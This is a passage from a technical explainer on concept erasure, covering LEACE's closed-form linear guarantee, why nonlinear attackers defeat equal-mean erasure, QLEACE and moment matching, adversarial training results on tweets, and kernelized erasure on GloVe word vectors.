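# Why No Method Can Guarantee Erasing a Concept Against Every Nonlinear Attacker

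## Concept erasure and the linear case that has an exact solution

Concept erasure edits a model's internal representations so that classifiers can no longer predict a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. Researchers use it to keep a classifier from using gender or race, to remove confounding information from document embeddings, and to test whether a language model relies on a feature by removing it and observing what changes. An exact formula, published in 2023, gives the smallest edit that works against linear classifiers. Nobody has found a comparable formula for classifiers of arbitrary form, or a guarantee that holds without strong assumptions about the data. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, still describe practitioners as choosing between linear erasure, which is provable but incomplete, and nonlinear erasure,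 which works better in tests but has little theory behind it.

A representation is the vector of numbers that a neural network produces from an input. The base version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, turns a short text into 768 numbers. In the example used here, the text is a professional biography, X is its vector, and C is the gender of the person described. The example comes from *Bias in Bios* (2019), for which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and inferred a binary gender from the pronouns.

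The study tested whether an occupation classifier treats women and men alike, and whether deleting first names and gendered words from the text would help. The deletions helped somewhat. With those words in place, the gap between women's and men's rates of correct classification correlated with the share of women in each occupation at 0.82 to 0.86, depending on how the classifier encoded the text. Without them, the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74. Other words in a biography act as proxies for gender, and a short list of deletions can't remove them all.

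Concept erasure therefore edits the numbers instead of the words. An eraser is a function f that turns X into an edited vector R = f(X). It is label-free if it takes only X as input, and an oracle eraser if it also takes C. An attacker is any classifier used to predict C from R, and a probe is a classifier that researchers train on R to estimate how well an attacker could predict C. R should also stay useful for predicting a task label Y, here the person's occupation.

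### What it means to guard a concept

Whether an eraser succeeds depends on which classifiers the attacker can use. This set of classifiers is called a function class, and one example is the set of all linear functions. R guards C against a function class if no classifier in the class predicts C better than the best constant guess. In the biographies, the best constant guess gives everyone the same probability of being a woman, equal to the share of women in the data. A loss function determines which predictions count as better, and the choice of loss matters.

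Full independence is a much stronger condition: the distribution of R is the same for every value of C. If R has the same distribution for women and men, then so does anything computed from R, and no attacker can do better than a constant guess. If the two distributions differ, some set of vectors is more likely for one gender than for the other. An attacker can check whether R falls in that set, raise or lower its probability of "woman" slightly to match, and get a lower expected log loss than any constant guess. Its accuracy may not improve, though. If 90% of the people in a dataset are men, evidence that lowers the probability of "man" to 80% for some people still leaves "man" as the best guess. So under log loss, R guards C against every function class exactly when R and C are independent.

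In information theory, the entropy H(C) = −Σ P(C=c) log₂ P(C=c) measures uncertainty about C in bits. It equals 1 when the two genders are equally common. H(C|R) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing R. The mutual information I(R;C) = H(C) − H(C|R) is the number of bits that R reveals about C, and it is zero exactly when R and C are independent.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version of this quantity for limited attackers. They replace H(C|R) with the lowest expected log loss that any function in a given class can reach. Enlarging the class never raises that minimum, and the starting uncertainty stays at H(C) as long as the class contains every constant guess, so the measured leakage never falls as the class grows. With no restriction on the attacker, the leakage equals I(R;C). Ravfogel, Goldberg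 and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use this quantity to define guardedness: R guards C when the leakage to the class is below some small ε.

The data-processing inequality states that computation cannot create information: I(g(R);C) ≤ I(R;C) for any function g. If R is independent of C, no later processing of R can recover C. However, the inequality fails for the information that a limited attacker can use, as Xu and colleagues illustrate with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. A representation that hides C from linear classifiers may therefore reveal C after one more step of processing, and Ravfogel and colleagues construct such a case using only a classifier with several output classes.

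Attacker accuracy can be calculated from total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. Let TV be this distance between the distributions of R among women and among men. If the genders are equally common, the best possible attacker is right with probability ½ + TV/2. In this balanced case, TV² is at most 2 ln 2 · I(R;C), so TV must be small when mutual information is small. For example, a leak of 0.01 bits limits every attacker to about 56% accuracy.

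Kernels let linear methods work on nonlinear features. A kernel is a similarity function k(x, x′) that equals the inner product of x and x′ after a fixed nonlinear feature map is applied to both. In two dimensions, for example, (x·x′)² is the inner product of (x1², √2·x1x2, x2²) and the same vector computed from x′. A linear method that uses this kernel in place of the ordinary inner product therefore works with squares and products of the coordinates. Other kernels correspond to infinitely many features. Some measures of dependence, including HSIC, use kernels in this way.

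### Equal means are enough against linear attackers

Independence is a demanding condition, and for linear attackers something far simpler suffices. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that the following statements are equivalent whenever R has a finite mean and every value of C has positive probability:

- R guards C against all linear predictors, under every convex loss.
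- The mean of R is the same for every value of C.
- Every coordinate of R has zero covariance with C.

They add a fourth, a fairness condition: every linear function of R has the same average output in each group.

To see why equal means protect C, take any linear predictor η(r) = Br + β and any loss L that is convex in the prediction. Jensen's inequality holds that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Apply it within the group C = c:

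E[ L(η(R), c) | C=c ] ≥ L( B·E[R | C=c] + β, c ) = L( B·E[R] + β, c )

The equality on the right uses the assumption that all groups share the mean E[R]. The vector B·E[R] + β is constant across people. Averaging over the groups shows that the predictor does no better than this constant, and hence no better than the best constant. In effect, a linear predictor can never have a lower loss than it would if every biography were moved to its group's mean, which here is the same for every group.

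Conversely, if the class means differ, some linear classifier beats the best constant prediction, which is P(C=1) for every input. When logistic regression starts at that constant, the gradient of the expected log loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(R, C). For a binary C, this covariance equals P(C=1) · (E[R | C=1] − E[R]), which is nonzero when the means differ, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

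The theorem applies to convex losses, and classification accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose R is a single number and the genders are balanced. Every man has R = 0, nine women in ten have R = −1, and the tenth has R = 9. Both group means are 0, so the theorem applies, and a logistic regression trained to its optimum outputs a constant. Yet the linear threshold rule "woman if R is below −0.5" is right 95% of the time. He, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the same issue in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* for AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Equal means do not make every linear score useless by that measure. The example above is contrived, but it shows that "no linear classifier can detect the concept" is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

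### The smallest edit

Many erasers equalise the group means. Replacing every vector by zero does it. Belrose and colleagues look for the one that changes X least, among affine maps f(x) = Ax + b:

minimise E‖AX + b − X‖² subject to Cov(AX + b, C) = 0

Let μ be the mean of X, S its covariance matrix and U = Cov(X, C). Since covariance is linear, the constraint is AU = 0. The shift b doesn't affect this constraint, and the b that changes X least keeps the overall mean at μ.

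The trick is to whiten the data first, which means multiplying x − μ by the matrix W = S^(−1/2), so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. (If some directions of X have no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) Every coordinate of X − μ is a weighted sum of whitened coordinates, and so is every coordinate of the edited vector. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated with unit variance, the mean squared difference between two such sums is just the sum of the squared differences between their weights. Now rotate the whitened space so that a few coordinates span everything correlated with C; for a binary concept, one is enough. The constraint forces the weights on those coordinates to zero. The cost is then lowest if all the other weights stay exactly as they were. Translating back gives LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure:

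f(x) = x − W⁻¹ Π W (x − μ)

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WU. The argument handles each output coordinate separately, so the same f is optimal for every way of measuring distance that comes from an inner product. For a binary concept U is a single vector u, and the formula simplifies to

f(x) = x − u · [uᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)] / [uᵀS⁻¹u]

Take two equally likely classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. The overall mean is (0, 0). Pooling the classes adds 1 to the variance of x1, because the class means lie one unit either side of zero, so S has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it. The vector u points along the first axis. Its length cancels out of the formula, so take u = (1, 0). Up to a common factor, uᵀS⁻¹ is (1, −0.5), and therefore

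f(x1, x2) = (x1, x2) − (x1 − 0.5·x2, 0) = (0.5·x2, x2)

All the linear information about the class is in x1, so x1 must be removed. But x1 also correlates with x2, which has the same mean in both classes, so LEACE replaces x1 with its best linear prediction from x2. The mean squared edit is 1.75, compared with 2 for an orthogonal projection, which would set x1 to zero. Belrose and colleagues show that erasers should not, in general, be orthogonal projections, although earlier work had mostly assumed they should. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that when the data already have zero mean and identity covariance, LEACE removes the component of x along the direction between the class means, which is an orthogonal projection.

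An oracle eraser does better still. It knows the class of each point, so it can subtract the class mean and leave (x1 − 1, x2) or (x1 + 1, x2). This moves each point by a distance of 1 and keeps all the variation within each class. But someone must supply the true gender with every biography at the time of use.

If the two classes in this example are Gaussian, LEACE achieves full independence, because x2 then has the same distribution in both. If they are not Gaussian, their distributions can differ even when their means and covariances are equal. When only the means are equal, an attacker that uses squares of the coordinates can exploit the difference in spread.

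On the BERT embeddings of the biographies, LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender by removing a single dimension. It ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE, an earlier method that searches for the projection by gradient descent. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in the rate of correct classification, measured as a root mean square over occupations, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the occupation classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158, so most of the fairness gain had depended on not retraining the classifier. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, because equal means across all biographies do not imply equal means within an occupation such as nursing or surgery.

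### Why this problem has a formula

The derivation works because of three properties of the linear problem.

The constraint AU = 0 is a finite set of linear equations in the entries of A, 768 of them for gender in BERT's 768 dimensions. The objective is quadratic in A, so minimising it under these equations is a least-squares problem, which linear algebra solves exactly. Only means and covariances have to be estimated from data. For BERT, S has 295,296 distinct entries, but each is an ordinary average whose error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and a program can accumulate all of them in one pass over the data.

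All three properties are lost when full independence replaces linear guardedness. For every set, the probability that f(X) lands in it must now be the same for every value of C, which gives infinitely many conditions. These conditions are not linear in f, because f appears inside the event whose probability must match. They also depend on the whole distribution of X within each group, which no fixed list of averages captures in general. As Saillenfest (2026) points out in *MUtE*, a constant f satisfies every condition. It keeps nothing of X, so any sensible formulation must also require R to keep as much of X as possible. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari et al., 2026) sets up a version of this problem with kernels and arrives at an optimisation problem with no closed-form solution. Belrose and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that editing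 X to stop a general nonlinear attacker without badly damaging X is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arise.

Even the linear guarantee is exact only for the distribution or dataset whose moments the formula uses. According to He and colleagues, an optimally trained linear probe scores at chance on the fitting data by construction, so running one there tests nothing. New biographies have slightly different means and covariances, so a little linear leakage can return. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore distinguish guardedness over the population from guardedness on a finite sample, and leave it to future work to derive precise bounds relating the two.

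A larger failure is possible if the model that produces X keeps training after the eraser is fitted. According to *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), the encoder can then move private information into directions that the old projection does not remove. Its remedy is to refit the eraser every five training epochs.

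## Two groups with equal means but different spreads

Linear guardedness depends only on group means, so a representation can guard C against every linear attacker and still reveal it almost perfectly to a nonlinear one. Suppose women and men are equally common. Within each group, the d coordinates of X are independent normal variables with mean 0, and their variance is 1 for women and 4 for men. Both group means are zero, so LEACE returns every vector unchanged.

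An attacker only has to measure the length of the vector. The squared length ‖x‖² averages d for women and 4d for men, and comparing the two densities gives the best possible rule: answer "man" if ‖x‖² exceeds (8/3)·ln 2·d, or about 1.85d. With two coordinates this rule is right 74% of the time, and with ten coordinates 93%. With BERT's 768 coordinates, women's vectors have lengths near 27.7 and men's near 55.4, with standard deviations of about 0.7 and 1.4, so the rule practically never fails. The best linear threshold rule looks at a single direction, for example "man if x1 is above 1.36", and is right 58% of the time. (Equal means don't rule this out, since accuracy isn't a convex loss.)

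An affine label-free eraser f(x) = Ax + b turns the covariance S_c of group c into A S_c Aᵀ. If it is to stop attackers that use squares and products of coordinates, both groups must end up with the same covariance:

A(S₁ − S₀)Aᵀ = 0

Here S₀ is the women's covariance and S₁ is the men's, so S₁ − S₀ = 3I and the condition becomes AAᵀ = 0. The diagonal entries of AAᵀ are the squared lengths of the rows of A, so every row must be zero. The only affine eraser that works therefore maps every vector to the same point.

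A nonlinear eraser that replaces x with x/‖x‖ does far better. Within each group, the density of X depends only on the vector's length, so x/‖x‖ is uniform on the unit sphere for both women and men. R is therefore independent of C, and the eraser discards only the length, one number out of 768. An oracle eraser can instead halve every man's vector, which gives both groups the distribution N(0, I). The table compares the mean squared edit of these erasers for d = 768.

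| Eraser | Uses C? | Mean squared edit | Is R independent of C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | no | 0 | no |
| Best affine map, A = 0 | no | 1,920 | yes |
| Rescale every vector to length 41.6 | no | about 193 | yes |
| Halve men's vectors | yes | 384 | yes |
| Multiply women's vectors by 1.5 and men's by 0.75 | yes | 192 | yes |

The length 41.6 in the third row is the average length over both groups, which makes the edit as small as possible for this kind of map. The edit is barely larger than the oracle eraser's in the last row, because in 768 dimensions the length of x already identifies its group. In one dimension, the same map keeps only the sign of x, and its edit is about four times as large as the oracle's.

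The smallest edit therefore depends on which functions f are allowed and whether f takes C as an input. An affine eraser has to remove only one dimension to guard a binary concept against linear attackers, but in this example it has to remove everything to guard against nonlinear ones. The sphere map worked because the formulas for both distributions were known, and nobody has such formulas for BERT's embeddings of biographies.

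### When the difference in spread has mixed signs

Men may vary more than women in some directions and less in others. Suppose there are two dimensions, x1 and x2, which are uncorrelated in both groups. Their variances are 1 and 4 for women and 4 and 1 for men, so S₁ − S₀ has 3 and −3 on its diagonal. The sum x1 + x2 and the difference x1 − x2 each have variance 5 in both groups, so an eraser can keep either one. It can't keep both, because their covariance is −3 for women and 3 for men.

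The least-squares argument that gives LEACE its closed form no longer applies here. LEACE's constraint AU = 0 is linear in A, so the average of two matrices that satisfy it also satisfies it. The new constraint is quadratic in A, so averaging can violate it. Projecting onto x1 + x2 and projecting onto x1 − x2 are both optimal solutions, but their average is the map x/2, which halves every vector and removes no information about the group.

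An affine label-free eraser can keep at most z + min(p, q) directions, where p, q and z are the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues of S₁ − S₀. It reaches that number by keeping all the directions with eigenvalue zero and pairing positive directions with negative ones, weighted so that the men's extra variance in one cancels their missing variance in the other. No kept direction can lie entirely among the positive eigenvectors, because men always vary more there, so the eraser can keep at most d − p directions. The same argument for the negative eigenvectors gives a limit of d − q. With 768 dimensions and no zero eigenvalues, at most 384 directions survive. If the group means also differ, the eraser must also satisfy AU = 0. Unless the groups are Gaussian, meeting the conditions on both variances and means is guaranteed to stop only attackers that use quadratic functions.

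### Polynomial attackers and higher moments

The same reasoning extends to an attacker that uses any polynomial in the coordinates of R, as Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. A moment of order n is the average of a product of n coordinates, with repeats allowed. If all moments up to order N are the same for every value of C, no polynomial predictor of degree N beats the best constant under any convex loss. Conversely, if no such predictor beats the best constant under cross-entropy loss, all those moments must match. A polynomial is a linear function of its monomials, so this result is the theorem about equal means applied to a vector of all monomials up to degree N.

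That list grows quickly. For d = 768 there are 295,296 monomials of degree two, about 75.8 million of degree three and 14.6 billion of degree four. In the *Bias in Bios* dataset, this means about 190 third-degree averages to match for every biography available to estimate them from. The equations for an affine eraser also get harder as the degree rises, because the condition on moments of order n has degree n in the entries of A. Editing the list of monomials directly with LEACE would avoid those equations, but the edited list usually isn't the list of monomials of any actual vector. Kernel erasure has the same problem.

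No finite list of matching moments guarantees that a concept is erased. Let R be a single number that follows N(0, 1) for women. For men, let it equal −√3, 0 or √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The two groups agree on every moment up to the fifth: the odd moments are zero, the second is 1 and the fourth is 3. The sixth is 15 for women and 9 for men. By the theorem, no polynomial of degree five or less can improve on a constant guess. But an attacker that checks whether R is one of the men's three values is right with probability 1. A distribution on n suitably chosen points can match the first 2n − 1 moments of N(0, 1), so a pair of groups like this exists for every degree. If R is bounded, matching all its moments makes the two distributions equal.

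How soon a trained attacker would exploit higher moments is an empirical question. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers first rely on means and covariances and only later in training on higher-order statistics. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by editing images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another, such as giving pictures of trucks the statistics of birds. They then measured how often a network labelled the edited images as the second class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the convolutional network ConvNeXt V2 did so over 40% of the time after about 1,000 training steps, compared with 10% for random guessing. Later in training the rate fell, often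 to below 10%. If an eraser equalises only means and covariances, a briefly trained probe may therefore fail to recover the concept while the same probe succeeds after longer training.

### Matching covariances when the eraser sees C

The edit in that experiment has an exact formula, which comes from optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another while moving points as little as possible. To give a group with mean μ₀ and covariance S₀ the mean μ₁ and covariance S₁, apply

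T(x) = M(x − μ₀) + μ₁, where M = S₀^(−1/2) (S₀^(1/2) S₁ S₀^(1/2))^(1/2) S₀^(−1/2)

If both groups are Gaussian, T turns one distribution into the other exactly, with the smallest mean squared edit of any map that does. For other distributions with finite second moments, T still matches the mean and covariance with the smallest possible mean squared edit, but the higher moments may differ. In the running example, mapping men to women gives S₀ = 4I and S₁ = I, so M = ½I.

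The computation needs memory proportional to d² and time proportional to d³, which is easy at 768 dimensions but difficult for images. Belrose and colleagues used images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, and at that size each covariance matrix has about 150 million entries. They also assembled a new dataset with 20,000 images per class, partly to estimate those matrices well.

Moving one group onto the other is usually wasteful when both can move. Quirke and Belrose work out where they should meet, and call the resulting eraser QLEACE. The common mean is the overall mean, and the common covariance S* is the unique positive definite solution of

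S* = Σ P(C=c) · (S*^(1/2) S_c S*^(1/2))^(1/2)

The transport map above then moves each group to this target. In the example, S* = s²I, so the equation reduces to s = ½·1 + ½·2 = 1.5, which gives the eraser in the last row of the table. Because the groups in the example are Gaussian, no eraser, affine or not, can achieve full independence with a mean squared edit below 192. The label-free sphere map's mean squared edit is within 1% of that bound.

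QLEACE extends LEACE but has stricter requirements. Every covariance must have full rank, and the equation for S* generally needs an iterative solver, although the maps have an explicit formula once S* is known. QLEACE also needs the true value of C for every vector it edits, which is inconvenient in practice and weakens the guarantee. The data-processing inequality ensures that R reveals no more about C than X did, but only for label-free erasers. An oracle eraser computes R from both X and C, so R can reveal more. Suppose the original coordinates are whole numbers, like pixel values, and the eraser multiplies the women's by 1.5 and the men's by 0.75. Any coordinate that comes out as 0.75 or 2.25 must then belong to a man, whatever the means and covariances are. Quirke and Belrose describe the same problem geometrically. Pixel values fill a box, and QLEACE stretches the box into a differently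 slanted shape for each class.

In Quirke and Belrose's experiments, the concept to erase was the class label of an image, and the attacker was a network trained from scratch on the edited images. They measured difficulty by the area under the curve of validation loss against the number of training images, where a larger area means slower learning. On CIFAR-10 with normalised pixels, a plain feedforward network scored 7.14 on the original images, 8.49 after LEACE and 11.41 after QLEACE. ConvNeXt V2 scored 5.09, 5.20 and 1.67, so QLEACE made the labels much easier for this convolutional network to learn. On images without this normalisation, ConvNeXt and an image transformer called Swin V2 learned slowly at first, but after roughly 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. It also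 occurred with simpler architectures, in every two- and three-layer feedforward network they trained on the larger dataset with 20,000 images per class.

They also tried two ways to avoid injecting information. ALF-QLEACE, which is label-free, applies LEACE and then projects out, one at a time, the directions in which some class's covariance differs most from the average. It can't backfire in this sense, but it leaves some quadratic information in place. In the example with N(0, I) and N(0, 4I), it would make no progress until it had deleted everything, because each group's covariance differs from the average by 1.5 in every direction. In most of their tests, it slowed learning less than LEACE alone did. The other method adjusts the images directly by gradient descent until the class means and covariances nearly agree. This avoided backfiring, but it produces only an edited dataset, not a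 function f that can be applied to new images. They conclude that practitioners should be cautious with all the quadratic methods and that LEACE is the reliable one, at least for slowing learning.

There is a little informal evidence that covariance differences also matter inside ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. A reader's comment on d_model's forum post *discovering concept editing algorithms with llm agents* reports that, after an edit removed mean differences between structural classes, a further edit inspired by QLEACE lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acid by 2%. The commenter concludes that the model still used the shape of the classes' distributions. That may be right, but almost any edit to a network's activations lowers accuracy somewhat, so a 2% drop is weak evidence.

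### Linear classifiers stacked on a guarded representation

An attacker can get past linear guardedness without explicitly computing squares or cubes. Suppose an employer predicts occupation from R with a log-linear model, which turns linear scores into probabilities, and an attacker sees only the predicted occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues ask whether those predictions can reveal gender. They can't if R is fully independent of gender, but if R is only linearly guarded, the answer depends on the number of occupations.

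For two occupations, they prove a positive result about a simplified family of attackers. Each attacker draws a hyperplane through the space and outputs probability δ for "woman" on one side and 1 − δ on the other, for a fixed δ. If R leaks less than ε to this family, the predicted occupation also leaks less than ε to it. This holds because the occupation classifier also splits the space along a hyperplane, so a guess about gender from the predicted occupation takes at most two values, one on each side. Some attacker in the family makes the same guess directly from R, so an attacker can learn nothing from the prediction that it couldn't already learn from R.

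The simplification matters because ordinary logistic regression changes its output smoothly and can't make a small jump at a boundary. The groups N(0, I) for women and N(0, 4I) for men have equal means, so R guards gender against ordinary logistic regression. But if an occupation classifier answers "surgeon" whenever x1 exceeds 1.36, it gives that answer for 25% of men and 9% of women, so the predicted occupation reveals something about gender. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the same threshold rule shows that R doesn't guard gender against the simplified family.

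Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version for accuracy. Suppose the genders are equally common and no linear rule beats chance by ε or more. Then for any two-class linear classifier, the differences between the genders in how often it predicts each label add up to at most 4ε. In the surgeon example, the best linear rule beats chance by 8 percentage points, and the two labels differ by 16 points each, for a total of 32, which is exactly the limit.

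With more than two occupations, the protection can disappear completely. Suppose four equally large clusters lie in the plane, one in each quadrant and all equally far from both axes. The upper-right and lower-left clusters contain women, and the other two contain men. Both group means are at the origin, so no linear predictor beats a constant under log loss. But a four-class log-linear model with weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), for some α > 0, predicts which quadrant a point lies in. At the point (2, 1), for example, its scores are 3α, −α, −3α and α, so it predicts the first class. A second log-linear model that sees only the predicted class can then identify gender without error by assigning classes one and three to women and the others to men.

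Each of the four scores is a linear function of R, so each has the same average for women and men and is useless to a linear attacker. The leak comes from choosing the largest score, which isn't a linear operation. According to a footnote in *LEACE*, the construction doesn't contradict the linear guarantee because two classifiers stacked in this way are no longer a linear classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example to any arrangement in which hyperplanes divide the space into regions that each contain only one gender. A log-linear model with enough classes can then identify the region and so reveal nearly the full bit of information about gender.

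A similar trick partly works for the example with different spreads. If a three-class model has the scores x1, −x1 and 1.36, the third class scores highest when x1 lies between −1.36 and 1.36, which happens for 83% of women and 50% of men. Guessing "woman" for that class and "man" for the other two is right 66% of the time, compared with 58% for a single threshold. More classes can bound the region around the origin from more directions and so approximate the rule based on length.

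Ravfogel and colleagues tested both results on BERT embeddings of the biographies, after using RLACE to hide gender. Log-linear models then predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing the majority. For 15 random pairs of occupations, a two-class classifier trained to predict occupation leaked little about gender. One trained to leak gender leaked somewhat more, which they attribute to RLACE's imperfect generalisation to new biographies. When the classifier trained to leak gender had four to eight classes, its output recovered almost all the information about gender. Its classes no longer represented occupations, because it was trained to make them reveal gender. The experiment shows that a softmax classifier can extract the information, but not how much of it an ordinary classifier for many occupations would reveal.

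## Adversarial and kernel erasure when the attacker changes

The obvious way to stop nonlinear attackers is to train the eraser against one. In the late 2010s, researchers often did this with adversarial training, in which an encoder network produces R while an adversary network learns to predict C from R. The encoder's loss falls when the adversary's loss rises. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much of C remained in R once the adversary's accuracy had dropped to chance.

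In their setup X is the text of a tweet. The encoder f is an LSTM, a network that reads the text word by word, and it also acts as the eraser. A task classifier g predicts Y from R = f(X), and the adversary a predicts C from R. Both are small networks with one hidden layer. Training minimises two losses at once:

for a: L(a(R), C)

for f and g: L(g(R), Y) − λ·L(a(R), C)

Gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, updates both the encoder and the adversary in a single backward pass. A layer between them leaves R unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, so the adversary is trained to lower its loss while the encoder is trained to raise it.

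If the adversary a were always the best classifier of its kind for the current encoder, training against it would reduce how much of the concept such classifiers can recover from the representation R. But a is a single set of weights, updated while the encoder keeps changing. Suppose a predicts "woman" whenever the first coordinate of R is positive. The encoder can cause a to misclassify by flipping the sign of that coordinate, which removes no information.

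Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets, DIAL and PAN16. For DIAL, an earlier project had inferred from location and wording whether each author wrote African-American or Standard American English, which Elazar and Goldberg used as a proxy for race. For PAN16, annotators had recorded the gender and age group of 436 Twitter users. With emojis and mentions removed from the text, one task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. Each training set had at least 160,000 tweets and each development set had 10,000, balanced so that random guessing scores 50% on both the task and the concept.

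After 50 passes through the data on sentiment and race, the adversary scored 49.0% on the development set, which looks like complete erasure. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new attacker on the finished encoder's output, using the same architecture and the same tweets, and it scored 56.0%. With 10,000 test tweets the standard error is about half a point, so chance doesn't explain the difference. On 166,000 further tweets that the encoder hadn't been trained on, the attacker scored 59.7%.

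The other combinations gave the same picture. The adversary ended near 50% every time, and the new attacker didn't:

| Task | Concept | Network trained directly on the concept | New attacker, encoder trained without adversary | New attacker, encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
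| Mention | age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the race leakage on the sentiment task, measured by how far accuracy exceeded 50%. It removed about a sixth of the gender leakage.

### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to fix this by making the adversary stronger. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 helped for gender and age, though the best size was 8,000 for one and 500 for the other, and it didn't help for race on the sentiment task. Raising λ had similarly mixed effects, and at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier stopped learning. Training against five adversaries with different random starting weights lowered the race attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten adversaries the model could no longer learn the main task. Deeper adversaries, dropout, periodically resetting the adversary's weights, and combining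 the methods that had worked all brought no improvement. In all these runs on balanced data, every attacker's accuracy stayed at least 3.2 points away from 50%.

On a less balanced dataset, where race and sentiment were correlated, larger adversaries made erasure less effective. The new attacker beat chance by 10.6 points after standard adversarial training and by 13.8 to 19.4 points when the adversary had a larger hidden layer.

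Adversarial training had not fully cleaned even the tweets the encoder was trained on, so overfitting does not explain the gap. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, the attackers still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. Part of the leak may come from rare words, which the encoder had seen too seldom to learn to hide. Tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified correctly tended to contain rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly.

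They advised against trusting the adversary's score during training and recommended checking it with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data. This wasn't standard practice at the time, and they pointed to a privacy paper from the same year that reported only the adversary's own accuracy.

Even a perfectly trained adversary can miss information about a concept if its loss function is unsuitable. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) shows this for squared error with a toy dataset. In two of its dimensions, a hidden normal variable U with mean zero determines both X ≈ cos(πU/6) and the concept C = sin(πU/6). Given X, C is about equally likely to be +√(1 − X²) or −√(1 − X²), so its average is zero whatever X is. An adversary that minimises squared error therefore can't improve on guessing zero, although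 X determines the magnitude of C almost exactly. This problem doesn't arise for a binary concept, because the average of C given R is the probability that C = 1.

### A game in the kernel's feature space

Kernels seem to offer a way to keep the nonlinear attacker and avoid the unstable training. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, started from the game behind RLACE, in which the eraser picks a projection P and the attacker picks a linear classifier θ. They replaced each vector x with its feature vector φ(x) under a kernel:

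max over P, min over θ: Σ ℓ(cₙ, ⟨θ, Pφ(xₙ)⟩)

Here P removes a single direction w from the feature space. That space may have infinitely many dimensions, but they prove it's enough to search over w and θ that are weighted sums of the training points' feature vectors. This makes the game finite-dimensional, but evaluating the loss once on N training points still takes time proportional to N⁴, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations for their 7,350 training words.

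The Nyström approximation avoids this by comparing every vector with a small set of landmark points instead of the whole training set. In its usual form, it multiplies the list of kernel values k(ℓ₁, x), …, k(ℓ_L, x) by K^(−1/2), where K holds the landmarks' kernel values with one another. The result is a vector with L coordinates. Inner products between these vectors approximate the kernel and match it exactly when one of the two points is a landmark. With L = 1,024, the game becomes the linear game in 1,024 dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues also allowed P to be a weighted average of projections during training, which makes the problem convex for the attacker and concave for the eraser.

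The method worked within this feature space. A linear classifier on the projected features predicted gender with 50.59% accuracy, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the majority class.

But most applications need a vector in the original space, and Pφ(x) is usually not the feature vector of any point in that space. For example, the kernel (x·x′)² has features x1², √2·x1x2 and x2², so the point (1, 1) has features (1, √2, 1). If P removes the first feature, the result is (0, √2, 1). No point has these features, because x1² = 0 implies x1x2 = 0.

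Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a neural network f to find an approximate pre-image, minimising

‖Pφ(x) − φ(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)φ(f(x))‖²

The first term makes the features of f(x) match the projected features of x. The second penalises any component f(x) still has along the removed direction. The average relative error was 1.81%.

For the RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), some pre-image error is unavoidable. Since k(x, x) = 1 for every x, all feature vectors have length 1, and a projection shortens every vector it changes. So when P changes a vector, the result has no exact pre-image. An exact pre-image would give full independence, because two distributions with the same average RBF features are identical. If R had the features Pφ(X), equal group averages would mean equal distributions.

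### What other attackers recovered

The main experiment used 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors for the 15,000 words that lie furthest towards "he" or "she" along the line between those two words. C was the side on which a word lies. Every attacker predicted C from the original vectors with over 99% accuracy, as expected, because a linear rule created the labels. Ravfogel and colleagues report that a kernel attacker still exceeded 99% after linear erasure.

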